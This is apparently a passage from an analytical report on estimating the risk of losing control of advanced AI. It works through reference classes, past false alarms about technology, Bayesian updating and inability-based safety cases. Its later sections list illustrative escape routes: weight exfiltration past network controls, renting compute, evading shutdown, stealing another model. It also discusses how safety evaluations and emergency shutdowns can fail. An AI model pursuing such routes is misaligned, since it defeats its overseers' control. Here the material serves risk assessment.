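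A statistician can also work out the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys formula. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. His results imply that he found 81, in nine categories. In a separate count, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate that he would have found about seven past technologies threatening.

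| What he counted | n | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies, estimated from today's share | About 7 | 11% | 6.3% | 35% | 43% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 28% | 33% |
| Single threatening inventions | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The Jeffreys calculations for the two ends of the range are 0.5/8 and 0.5/82. The shortcut 3/n is accurate for 81 cases but not for seven. The upper bounds also show that a short record can rule out very little. If 28% of these categories of invention led to extinction, humanity would still have a 1 in 20 chance of surviving nine of them.

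The tenfold difference between 6% and 0.6% comes entirely from counting categories instead of single inventions. The two estimates are consistent, because the 81 inventions in nine categories average nine per category, and nine inventions with a 0.6% risk each have a combined risk of about 5%, roughly the Jeffreys estimate for a category. Which estimate applies to superhuman AI depends on whether it counts as one invention or a whole category, and no timeline can settle that. Freitas-Groff ran into the same difficulty with AI systems, where his estimate of extinction risk rose by one or two orders of magnitude when he gave every AI company, patent or publication its own separate risk.

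The prior matters even more than the counting. Before any cases have come in, Laplace and Jeffreys both give 50%, which assumes that a threatening invention is as likely to end humanity as not. Somebody who finds this absurd could start from 0.1% and give that guess the same weight that Jeffreys gives to 50%. With that weight, the estimate after n harmless cases is the starting guess divided by n + 1. After nine harmless categories, 50% falls to 5%, and 0.1% falls to 0.01%. The record reduces both guesses tenfold but doesn't help us choose between them.

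The choice of prior would matter much less if there were a few actual events. If three of the 81 inventions had caused extinction on another planet with the same history, Laplace's prior would give an estimate of 4.8%, Jeffreys' would give 4.3%, and the person who started from 1 in 1,000 would get 3.7%. With no events, the estimates are 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.001%.

Freitas-Groff suggests treating the Jeffreys figures as an upper bound, since they start from 50% and ignore other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. But there is also reason to be cautious about the count of zero extinctions. If one of the inventions had ended humanity, nobody would be left to compile the list, so anyone who counts will find no extinctions, however dangerous the inventions were. His list also differs from a record of past alarms, because it includes inventions that he thinks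 could have looked threatening, whether or not anyone worried at the time.

### Reference class tennis

With so many classes available, each side of an argument can keep answering the other's class with one of its own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he objected to how people used the "outside view", which means predicting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the present one (the "inside view").

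Yudkowsky's example of a dispute over reference classes was about how AI would develop, not whether it would kill anyone. A contributor to the website Less Wrong had said that belief in an explosion of machine intelligence belonged with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he claimed had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson compared it instead with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each had started a period of faster growth, and Hanson extrapolated to a future economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and would conclude that people who expected things to go on much as before would look far too conservative. He complained that none of this helps anyone to predict, because whatever happens, somebody will be able to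 say afterwards which class it belonged to.

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for some problems. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before. Their record was a better guide than their plans because there were many cases, and the next essay was as similar to the earlier ones as those were to each other. Hanson's argument used four cases, with doubling times from 34 million years for animal brains to about 15 years for the modern economy. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that findings about students' homework applied here, and even less reason to think they justified telling people to stop considering other arguments.

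Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't, but maintained that he had in the post in question.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the analogy is convincing. He preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions, but causal arguments about self-improving AI have no track record either. Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor all agree that history offers no good match, but Yudkowsky thinks people should study the mechanism, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should leave the probabilities out of policy.

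Freitas-Groff responds to both of Yudkowsky's complaints. He says that reference classes should start a discussion, not end it. On reference class tennis, he argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and that people can see which class they must rely on to reach an extreme figure. Among his classes for extinction, only the deaths of megafauna after humans arrived give a probability well above 50%, so anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must rely heavily on that class or have a different kind of argument. He also thinks the classes make the risk large enough to take seriously without an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

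This is a good answer to people with extreme views, though the inventions class shows that even Freitas-Groff's low figures depend on the prior. It is less useful to a government that has to make a decision. His range reflects his own choices about what to include and isn't a confidence interval. It is also very wide, since the top, 1 in 6, is about 1,700 times the bottom, 1 in 10,000. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was only about 50 times the lower quartile. A safety rule that was worth its cost only if the risk exceeded 0.2% would be justified at the top of his range but not at the bottom.

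### What people mean by the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once heard someone say that because nobody has ever seen AGI take off, people have to use the outside view to understand it. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many take-offs to learn from. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he recommends giving up the term.

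Kokotajlo recommended avoiding the term "outside view" because its meaning had expanded. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to majority opinion, distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction, and setting a prior by intuition alone. His impression, which he did not check against data, was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted the other methods because of the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. Research showing that people predict better from past cases does not support rejecting an idea because it is weird.

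Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of the methods and says he loves reference classes. He only wants people to name the method they are using. In a critical review posted under the essay, one commenter argued that people misuse plenty of valuable terms, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this more moderate proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter still found the distinction between outside and inside methods useful, because people use outside methods to look for patterns and inside methods to look for mechanisms.

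The milder advice is enough for the dispute about AI. When a sceptic says that catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view", we can reasonably ask which cases she has counted and how many of them ended badly. If she has counted none, her claim is an intuition, which may be good but has no special authority. The same applies to the claim that more intelligent beings always displace less intelligent ones.

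Kokotajlo also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which can rest on fewer and less similar cases. By that test, most of the cases Freitas-Groff collected are analogies. There are enough car recalls to form a reference class for future recalls, but they have little in common with an AI system escaping control. Newly dominant species have more in common with it, but nearly all the evidence comes from humans.

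### No class, or too many?

It is more accurate to say that AI loss of control has too many possible reference classes, which give conflicting answers, than to say it has none. When these classes are compared, a low estimate is as open to challenge as a high one. Someone who bases a low estimate on asteroids and supernovas, for example, has to explain why a system that can pursue goals belongs in the same class.

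Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that none of these classes produces a number a government could rely on. Their objection that past events can't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI doesn't affect Freitas-Groff's tables, which take its arrival as given. But their objection about losing control of it does apply, because none of his cases involves people who built something more intelligent than themselves and then tried to keep control of it.

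The estimates differ mainly because people disagree about whether advanced AI will behave more like a new species with its own aims or more like an invention that people operate. More data about mammoths or recalls would not help settle that, but experiments on AI systems can provide some evidence.

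## Do past mistaken fears about technology make this one less likely?

People who argue from the counter-prior count past worries about technology, whereas Freitas-Groff counted threatening inventions. They say that earlier generations expected terrible things from novels, records and films, and that because very little of it happened, the fear that AI will escape control is probably mistaken too. Part of the argument's appeal is that people can use it without understanding AI.

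### The panic cycle

Grady and Castro (2023) wrote *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* for the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). They divide a typical scare into four stages. At first, few people know about the new tool, and fear is low. Alarm then spreads as critics, threatened industries, politicians and journalists repeat one another's claims. It subsides once the public has used the tool and likes it. Finally, the critics move on to the next invention.

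Skeptics of AI loss of control can cite many mistaken fears from the past. In 1878 the *New York Times* warned that nobody would dare speak freely at home once recording devices were around. In 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay. Herbert Samuel, the British Home Secretary, said in 1916 that films were to a considerable extent responsible for a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

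In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a similar pattern, which she called a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". In Greek myth, Sisyphus has to push the same stone uphill for ever. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her complaint that psychologists help to keep the cycle going and have little reason to examine their own methods. She is criticising how people study new technology, which doesn't imply that the technology is harmless. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies the idea to ethical worries about AI. It cites evidence of "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, but suggests only that some present concerns may fade in the same way.

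Grady and Castro's explanation for the cycle matters more than the examples. They think elites resent tools that let ordinary people create things, established industries fear competition, campaigners need funding and newspapers need readers. All these groups would raise the alarm whether or not the technology was dangerous. If that is right, widespread alarm about AI is very weak evidence of danger. Arguing that AI is different does not help either, because Grady and Castro observe that people who raise alarms often say this about the technology they fear.

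This is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence, but it is no reason to dismiss other evidence, such as the result of an experiment. The policy ITIF draws from it is much harder to defend. *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), ITIF's press release for the report, advised governments to put off any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle. That advice is safe only if governments already know that the alarm is false. A panic over a harmless tool does reach the last stage, but if the tool is dangerous, a government that waits for people to stop worrying may not act until after the damage.

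### Coffee

According to the blogger algon33, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander, who defends putting probabilities on unique events, objects that an example like this proves nothing. Someone else could cite tobacco or leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. Listing fears that came to nothing shows only that some fears are groundless, which people already knew. Those who use the argument would have to show that groundless fears are more common than justified ones, and hardly any of them have tried to count.

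Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, and the coffee story shows that worried people can be wrong about what is dangerous, but we can't learn from either story how often such mistakes happen.

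The fears about coffee may also have been partly right. algon33 points out that coffee houses were breeding grounds for revolution, that machines did put textile workers out of work, and that books did make people memorise less. A researcher scoring the fear of coffee houses has to decide whether it was that they would shelter rebels, which was correct, or that they would destroy society, which was wrong. Old complaints are often too vague to show which one people meant.

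People also confuse fears that proved false with campaigns that failed. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* tells the story of the Luddites, mostly skilled English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. They didn't stop the machines, and in the long run industry made people much richer. But for roughly three decades before the 1840s, wages and living standards did not rise along with productivity and profits, so the Luddites had good reason to fear for their own livelihoods. Their defeat is evidence about politics and doesn't belong on a list of mistaken predictions.

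### Counting alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came fairly close to the count that Alexander asks for, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 from Edward Lawless's 1977 book. Drawing on a generation of further research, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not.

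If the 31 cases were a random sample, the rate among all such alarms would probably be between 41% and 74%. But the sample is not random, because Lawless chose alarms that had become controversial. Mazur also counts a warning as "valid" if there was a real threat to health, which is far less than a catastrophe. Still, Lawless did not choose his cases for being silly, so they are a better guide than the examples of jazz and tooth decay.

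In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a collection of ignored warnings. The collection's editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They compared each with the conclusions of international scientific panels or, where there were none, with national reviews and journal articles.

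They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. On the scale they borrowed from climate research, "high confidence" begins at 67%. Their cases add up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
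| Undecided | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Never regulated | 11 | People raised an alarm but no government acted on it | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | A government acted and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

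The other three false alarms concerned irradiated food, a disease of maize and swine flu. The swine flu case shows how reasonable a false alarm can be. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. Officials knew that every new strain before it had caused a major epidemic, so their base rate was 100%. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce vaccine for the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the authorities stopped the programme after 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of a possible link between the vaccine and a rare neurological disease.

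Hansen and Tickner's definition suits their question, whether governments over-regulate, better than it suits the counter-prior. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so most people would call that alarm false, but it isn't among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. A supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is left out for the same reason. Counting only the four as false alarms gives a rate of 5%, while counting every case except the 28 real risks gives 68%.

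### Were the real risks real?

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published the first version of the study as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, which also found four false alarms among 88 cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of such a count but objected to how they had done it. He wrote that they had called many highly uncertain risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations between a substance and a disease as proof of cause. By such standards, Cox argued, even a risk that doesn't exist can count as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

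Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk because it had damaged certain very sensitive American forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. The assessment they rely on also found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be suffering. A sceptic could accept both findings and still think the alarm was exaggerated.

Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal, and Hansen and Tickner discussed the criticism again in their later chapter. They concede that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases a little differently. They respond that they set out their method openly so others could repeat it, and that the main finding should hold with so many cases. This answers only part of the criticism, since having many cases doesn't help if the criteria are biased in the same direction in all of them. But accepting Cox's argument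 wouldn't add many more false alarms. A case that loses the label "real" for lack of proof normally becomes undecided, because calling it false would require strong evidence of safety.

Even a perfect sorting of the 88 cases would not tell us how often alarms are true, because all of them came from people complaining about false alarms. It would instead test how reliable those critics are. Hansen and Tickner took 28 of the cases from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, and accepted two of those as false. Critics could list 88 supposed false alarms whether nine in ten alarms were true or only one in ten.

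Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers, because neither their own list nor the agency's earlier collection is a sample of all alarms. The two collections do show that a story about a famous false alarm needs checking before anyone uses it as evidence. People who check these stories also disagree about which alarms were false. Mazur is the source cited for calling the alarm false in seven of the 88 cases, but Hansen and Tickner class two of those seven, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, as real risks.

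### Warnings that people acted on

A warning can look mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In the 1970s, Americans debated the use of nitrites to preserve bacon and other cured meats, because scientists had found that nitrites react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. A ban might have led to more botulism, so the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after inspections began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the harmful substances. Hansen and Tickner report that two critics later listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

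Opponents of panic also cite such cases. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) calls nuclear weapons a "genuinely apocalyptic technology" and says the response was governance, beginning with a 1946 law that created civilian oversight. That is a precedent for acting on a warning, whatever it shows about AI. Grady and Castro also concede that a lack of harm doesn't show there was no risk, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks".

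Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 warnings concern real dangers and that action prevents the harm in 36 of those 40 cases. Only four warnings end in disaster, so a historian who counts disasters will conclude that 96% of the warnings were false. If a government relies on that conclusion and ignores the next 100 warnings, it can expect 40 disasters.

Sceptics can also use this point, because if people usually respond in time, the chance of a catastrophe is low even when the danger is real. This version of the counter-prior is more persuasive than the one about jazz because it doesn't assume the alarms were foolish. But the chance is then low because people respond, so it can't justify delaying the response, as ITIF wanted.

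However, people who issue warnings shouldn't claim a harmless outcome as a success without evidence that the response made a difference in that case. The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme did not prevent an epidemic, since it stopped early and the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. It is hard to say what film censorship achieved. Grady and Castro describe heavy censorship in the 1920s and 1930s, including a ban on *Scarface* in Birmingham and Kent, but few people now believe that this saved Britain from a crime wave.

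### Foolish fears and missing witnesses

*What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, a study of why people think new things corrupt the young, calls old complaints about technology "entertaining to review". That is a problem for anyone using them as data, because writers keep retelling absurd ones, such as the story about jazz and teeth. When a fear proves right, it becomes ordinary knowledge and people stop thinking of it as a fear. One of the 88 alleged false alarms, the claim that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, was true.

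The same study found that people who have personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. If familiarity calms people regardless of the facts, the public would stop worrying about a harmless technology, but might also stop worrying about one that did slow or hidden damage. The last stage of the panic cycle, when worry fades, would then be weak evidence that the technology was harmless.

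Selective memory can work in the other direction too. Most false alarms were dull and have been forgotten, and people who worry about AI prefer to remember warnings that proved right. Nobody can say which effect is larger without a list of alarms compiled before the results were known. Lawless's list is useful partly because he made it before opinion on many of the cases changed, and Mazur judged them afterwards.

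If a technology had caused human extinction, no one would be alive to report it, so Grady and Castro's claim that the "tech apocalypse never arrives" is the only one anyone could make about past fears of extinction. Suppose ten past technologies each had a 10% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If humanity did survive, a historian looking back would count ten false alarms. She would count the same ten if none of the technologies had been dangerous.

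Survival may still be evidence, though philosophers disagree about how far to discount it. In a well-known example, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every shot misses. He could not have observed his own death, but he can still sensibly suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival in the invented case favours harmless technologies over dangerous ones by about three to one.

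The difficulty also applies only to extinction, or something very close to it. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of survivors who could report it, and no technology has caused one by accident. That record is evidence against a catastrophic loss of control on that scale, though few past technologies resemble advanced AI, and those few resemble it poorly.

### Moral panics and engineering warnings

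Grady and Castro took their main historical cases from books, recorded sound and film, and most of the fears were about morals, taste or jobs. When a newspaper wrote that novels "corrupt all principles", it named no event that would show whether it was right. An engineer who warns that a reactor will overheat if its pumps fail describes a mechanism that other engineers can check. Even if people have usually been right to dismiss warnings like the newspaper's, that record is no reason to dismiss warnings like the engineer's.

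A threat model for loss of control belongs with the engineer's warning if it sets out specific steps that testers can check. Other worries about AI are closer to the older fears. Grady and Castro list job losses, declining intelligence, invasions of privacy and the end of humanity together, as the predictions of "AI doomers" and "doomsayers". Newspapers may have exaggerated the death of the college essay, but that isn't evidence about whether a model could evade its operators.

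Sceptics can fairly answer that a list of steps, which anybody can write, doesn't by itself turn a story into engineering. Mazur's findings offer a better check, because he looked for features that distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. According to Resources, warnings were more often true when the news came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from a government agent or a campaign group, and when they appeared on their own rather than among other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference, so sensational headlines are no sign that a warning is false, although Grady and Castro give them a good deal of weight.

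Warnings about loss of control are mixed on the first of these features. Some rest on published experiments from research institutes, while others come from campaigners and from companies with products to sell. The warnings do badly on the second feature, since they reach the public along with a dozen other worries about AI. But a warning can do badly on both and still be right. Rachel Carson wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist, when the public still remembered other recent scares, and Hansen and Tickner class that danger as real.

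The base rate depends heavily on which past fears are counted. Mazur's health controversies suggest that 58% of alarms are true, while complaints about novels and jazz would suggest that almost none are. Loss of control is more like the health controversies in that it has a mechanism people can study, but the 58% is not a probability of catastrophe, because most true warnings concern much smaller harms.

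### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose the sceptics are right and only 1 alarm in 20 is true, a far lower rate than Mazur's. Among 400 alarms, 20 would then be true and 380 false. Researchers look for evidence that always turns up when the danger is real, but for only 1 in 20 false alarms. They will find it for all 20 true alarms and 19 of the false ones. Of the 39 alarms with such evidence, 20 are true, or 51%, so the evidence raises the odds that an alarm is true from 1:19 to 20:19.

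Other starting points and other strengths of evidence give these results.

| Share of alarms that are true | Before the evidence | Evidence 2 times likelier if the danger is real | 20 times likelier | 400 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 17% | 80% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 10% | 51% | 95% |
| 18 in 31 (Mazur) | 58% | 73% | 97% | 99.8% |

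When two independent findings are each 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not, seeing both is 400 times more likely. A sceptic who starts by giving the danger a 1 in 20 chance of being real would therefore move to about 95% after seeing both. If she starts from 1 in 1,000, she would move to 29%.

Nobody knows how much the evidence about AI should change the odds suggested by past false alarms. Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a test environment that researchers designed to encourage such attempts. One person thinks this would rarely happen unless the danger was real, so she multiplies her odds of real danger by 20. Another thinks almost any capable model would do it in those conditions, including models that would never cause serious harm, so he leaves his odds unchanged. Experimental evidence could also be counted twice. If many of the past false alarms had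 experiments behind them too, as saccharin did, the mere existence of an experiment should not raise the odds by much.

A real danger also doesn't always end in catastrophe. If a danger has a 51% chance of being real, and people would fail to contain it one time in ten, the chance of catastrophe is about 5%.

The hypothetical safety rule from the dispute over the burden of proof pays for itself if the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe is above 0.2%. A sceptic who thinks that 1 in 20 alarms is true, and that people would fail to contain the danger 1 time in 10, should put that chance at 0.5% before looking at any evidence about AI, which is high enough to justify the rule.

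To reject the rule because of its cost, she would have to believe that fewer than 1 alarm in 500 ends in a catastrophe of that size. The record of past alarms can't establish this. By the 3/n shortcut, it would take about 1,500 comparable alarms without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound down to 0.2%. Mazur had 31 cases and Hansen and Tickner had 88, nearly all about health and the environment. She may still believe the figure is below 1 in 500, but she would be relying on her own judgement, as the forecasters of extinction do.

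Past mistaken fears about technology are moderate evidence against the fear of losing control of AI. They are a good reason to disregard how much alarm there is about AI, and to ask for findings that would be rare if the fear were mistaken. But they don't justify giving loss of control a probability so low that nobody needs to look for such findings.

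## How does an inability argument do without a base rate?

An inability argument sets an upper limit on the risk from one model in one period of use, based on what that model can do. The limit doesn't depend on a prior, so it is the same for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10%. Those two people can argue about past extinctions and past panics for a long time without either changing their estimate much.

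### The upper bound

Suppose a route to some harm includes a step, C, that nobody can skip. If the harm happens by that route, the model must have performed C, and so it must have been able to. Every case in which the harm happens is therefore a case in which the model can do C, and the harm can't be more probable than the ability:

P(harm by this route) ≤ P(the model can do C)

"Can" has to mean that the model would manage the step at least once in all the attempts it will get. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will fail nearly every test, but if its copies make 100,000 attempts in total, they will succeed about ten times.

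Most routes have several necessary steps, and each step sets its own limit. The lowest limit is the most useful, so testers look for the weakest step, the one the model is least likely to be able to perform. When there are several routes, their limits add up. Nobody can be sure of having listed every route, so the total also needs an allowance, u, for the chance that the harm comes by a route missing from the list. If the weakest steps of n listed routes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

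P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

Here is an example for an imaginary and not very capable model, with invented numbers.

| Route | Chance that the model can do each step | Weakest step | All steps multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape: its weights leave the developer's servers | Find credentials 60%; move a very large file past network controls 1%; pay for computers 30%; keep a copy running 20% | 1% | 0.036% |
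| Spread: it earns money online and copies itself until it is powerful | Open accounts 50%; make a profit 10%; evade attempts to shut it down 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Theft: it steals a more dangerous model from another company | Find a security weakness 40%; get into the servers 0.5%; move a very large file past network controls 1% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| Total | | 3.5% | 0.138% |

The chance of harm is at most 3.5% plus the allowance. If the allowance is 1%, the limit is 4.5%. The risk could be far below this limit, because the model may never try any of these things, and people may stop it if it does. Someone who had put the risk from this model at 10% has to lower that estimate to 4.5% or less, but someone who had put it at one in a million doesn't have to change it. The limit hardly affects forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, since they cover models that nobody has built yet.

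Adding the limits requires no assumption about how the routes are related. If two routes overlap, the sum counts some cases twice, so knowing about the overlap can lower the total. Escape and theft both require the model to move a very large file past network controls. If this takes the same ability in both cases, neither route is possible without that ability, so their combined limit is 1% and the total falls from 3.5% to 3%.

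### Why not multiply the steps?

Multiplying the chances for each step is correct only if the abilities are independent, like separate coin tosses. It gives a total about 25 times lower, which is tempting for a developer who wants to show that a model is safe, but abilities tend to occur together. A model skilled enough to get an enormous file past a company's network controls can almost certainly find a credential and rent a computer. If it always could, the chance that it can do all four steps would be 1%, the same as the weakest step, and the product would be too low by a factor of nearly 30. Testers' mistakes also tend to occur together, because testers who gave the model poor tools probably underrated it on every step.

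Carlsmith avoided this problem by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying such probabilities is valid even when the steps depend on one another. To do this for the escape, testers would need to know how likely the model is to be able to pay for computers, given that it can get past the network controls. They can't measure that if no model they have tested has got past the controls. The upper bound needs only one probability for each route.

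The drawback is that the limit can be much higher than the risk. Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe was 0.1%. Three routes and an allowance for unlisted routes would meet that target only if the four figures averaged 0.025% or less. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes an illustrative sketch with a much stricter target of less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An allowance small enough to meet that target seems hard to justify.

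### The robber and the diamond

Later work takes the term "inability argument" from Clymer and colleagues, who describe four ways to argue that a robber won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or we may have good reason to believe the head of the security service when she tells us that the diamond is safe (deference).

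An inability argument about AI has to hold even if the developer removes every restriction and lets anyone download the model. A control argument relies on restrictions such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well, so this argument depends on propensity. A deference argument relies on an AI adviser that has earned people's trust to judge whether other systems are safe.

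Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability. They expect that a system able to automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would also have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also expects such arguments to fail eventually, because future systems will probably exceed the capability threshold.

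Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument fits the upper bound quite well. The red team lists the routes, and the model's failure at the proxy tasks is the evidence for a low probability at the weakest step. Developers also have to argue that the model won't acquire the missing ability while it is in use, and that the red team is good enough at finding routes to justify a small allowance for missed ones. Clymer and colleagues make it optional for developers to attach a probability to each claim and combine them.

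### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Developers are meant to fill in the template for their own models.

The safety case template for inability arguments, which the British government's AI Security Institute helped to write, begins with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the system raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. Developers have to test at least the risk models that demand the least skill because, according to the Institute's summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a system incapable of the easiest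 risky actions is very likely to be incapable of harder ones.

Developers then choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To decide which scores are worrying, developers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search. They can measure this in experiments or ask experts to estimate it.

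Developers next choose the test conditions. A volunteer can work through the exercises while chatting with the model, or the model can work as an agent, alone or with hints from a tester. Developers need to test agents as well as chatbots because a skilled attacker might achieve more by building an agent than by asking questions. How much effort developers put into elicitation also depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough for a risk model about amateurs, but a risk model about a hostile state calls for the best known methods.

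The results have to show that the system can't lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level. Developers also need evidence that the testers made no serious errors and brought out the model's full ability, for example by training it further on worked solutions.

Goemans and colleagues then reason from the results of the exercises to their overall claim. If the model fails the exercises, it can't give the attacker the skills he lacks. If that holds for the easiest risk models, the system poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks. Each inference depends on a further claim, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks. They leave some of these claims as assumptions, including that they have identified every important reason testers might underestimate a model.

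They also avoid setting a numerical limit on risk, because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for advanced AI. They treat each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. That would be an improvement, because if four claims each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the argument could have up to a 20% chance of failing.

### When the AI system is the cause

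Goemans and colleagues designed their template to address people who attack with the help of AI, and left systems that act autonomously to later research. An argument about autonomous systems can follow much the same order and use some of the same tasks. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest that testers ask a model to identify weaknesses in a login system to find out whether it could break into a laboratory's servers by itself. The same exercise could test whether a model can help hackers.

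In misuse, a human attacker can do some of the steps himself, so testers have to measure how much the AI adds to what he could already do. That comparison doesn't apply to loss of control, where an AI system acting alone has to perform every necessary step, and failing at any one of them blocks the route. This makes the inability argument simpler and potentially stronger for loss of control than for misuse. But it holds only if nobody helps the AI. A model might pay someone to do the step it can't do, or its operators might give it access it could never have obtained by itself.

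The template's approach to unknown threats is harder to transfer to loss of control. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts can list from experience, and novel ones, which they can't. For novel attacks they rely on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. There are no conventional cases of catastrophic loss of control, so by this division every route to it is novel. The emergency procedure is also little use against a system that has already copied itself to someone else's computers.

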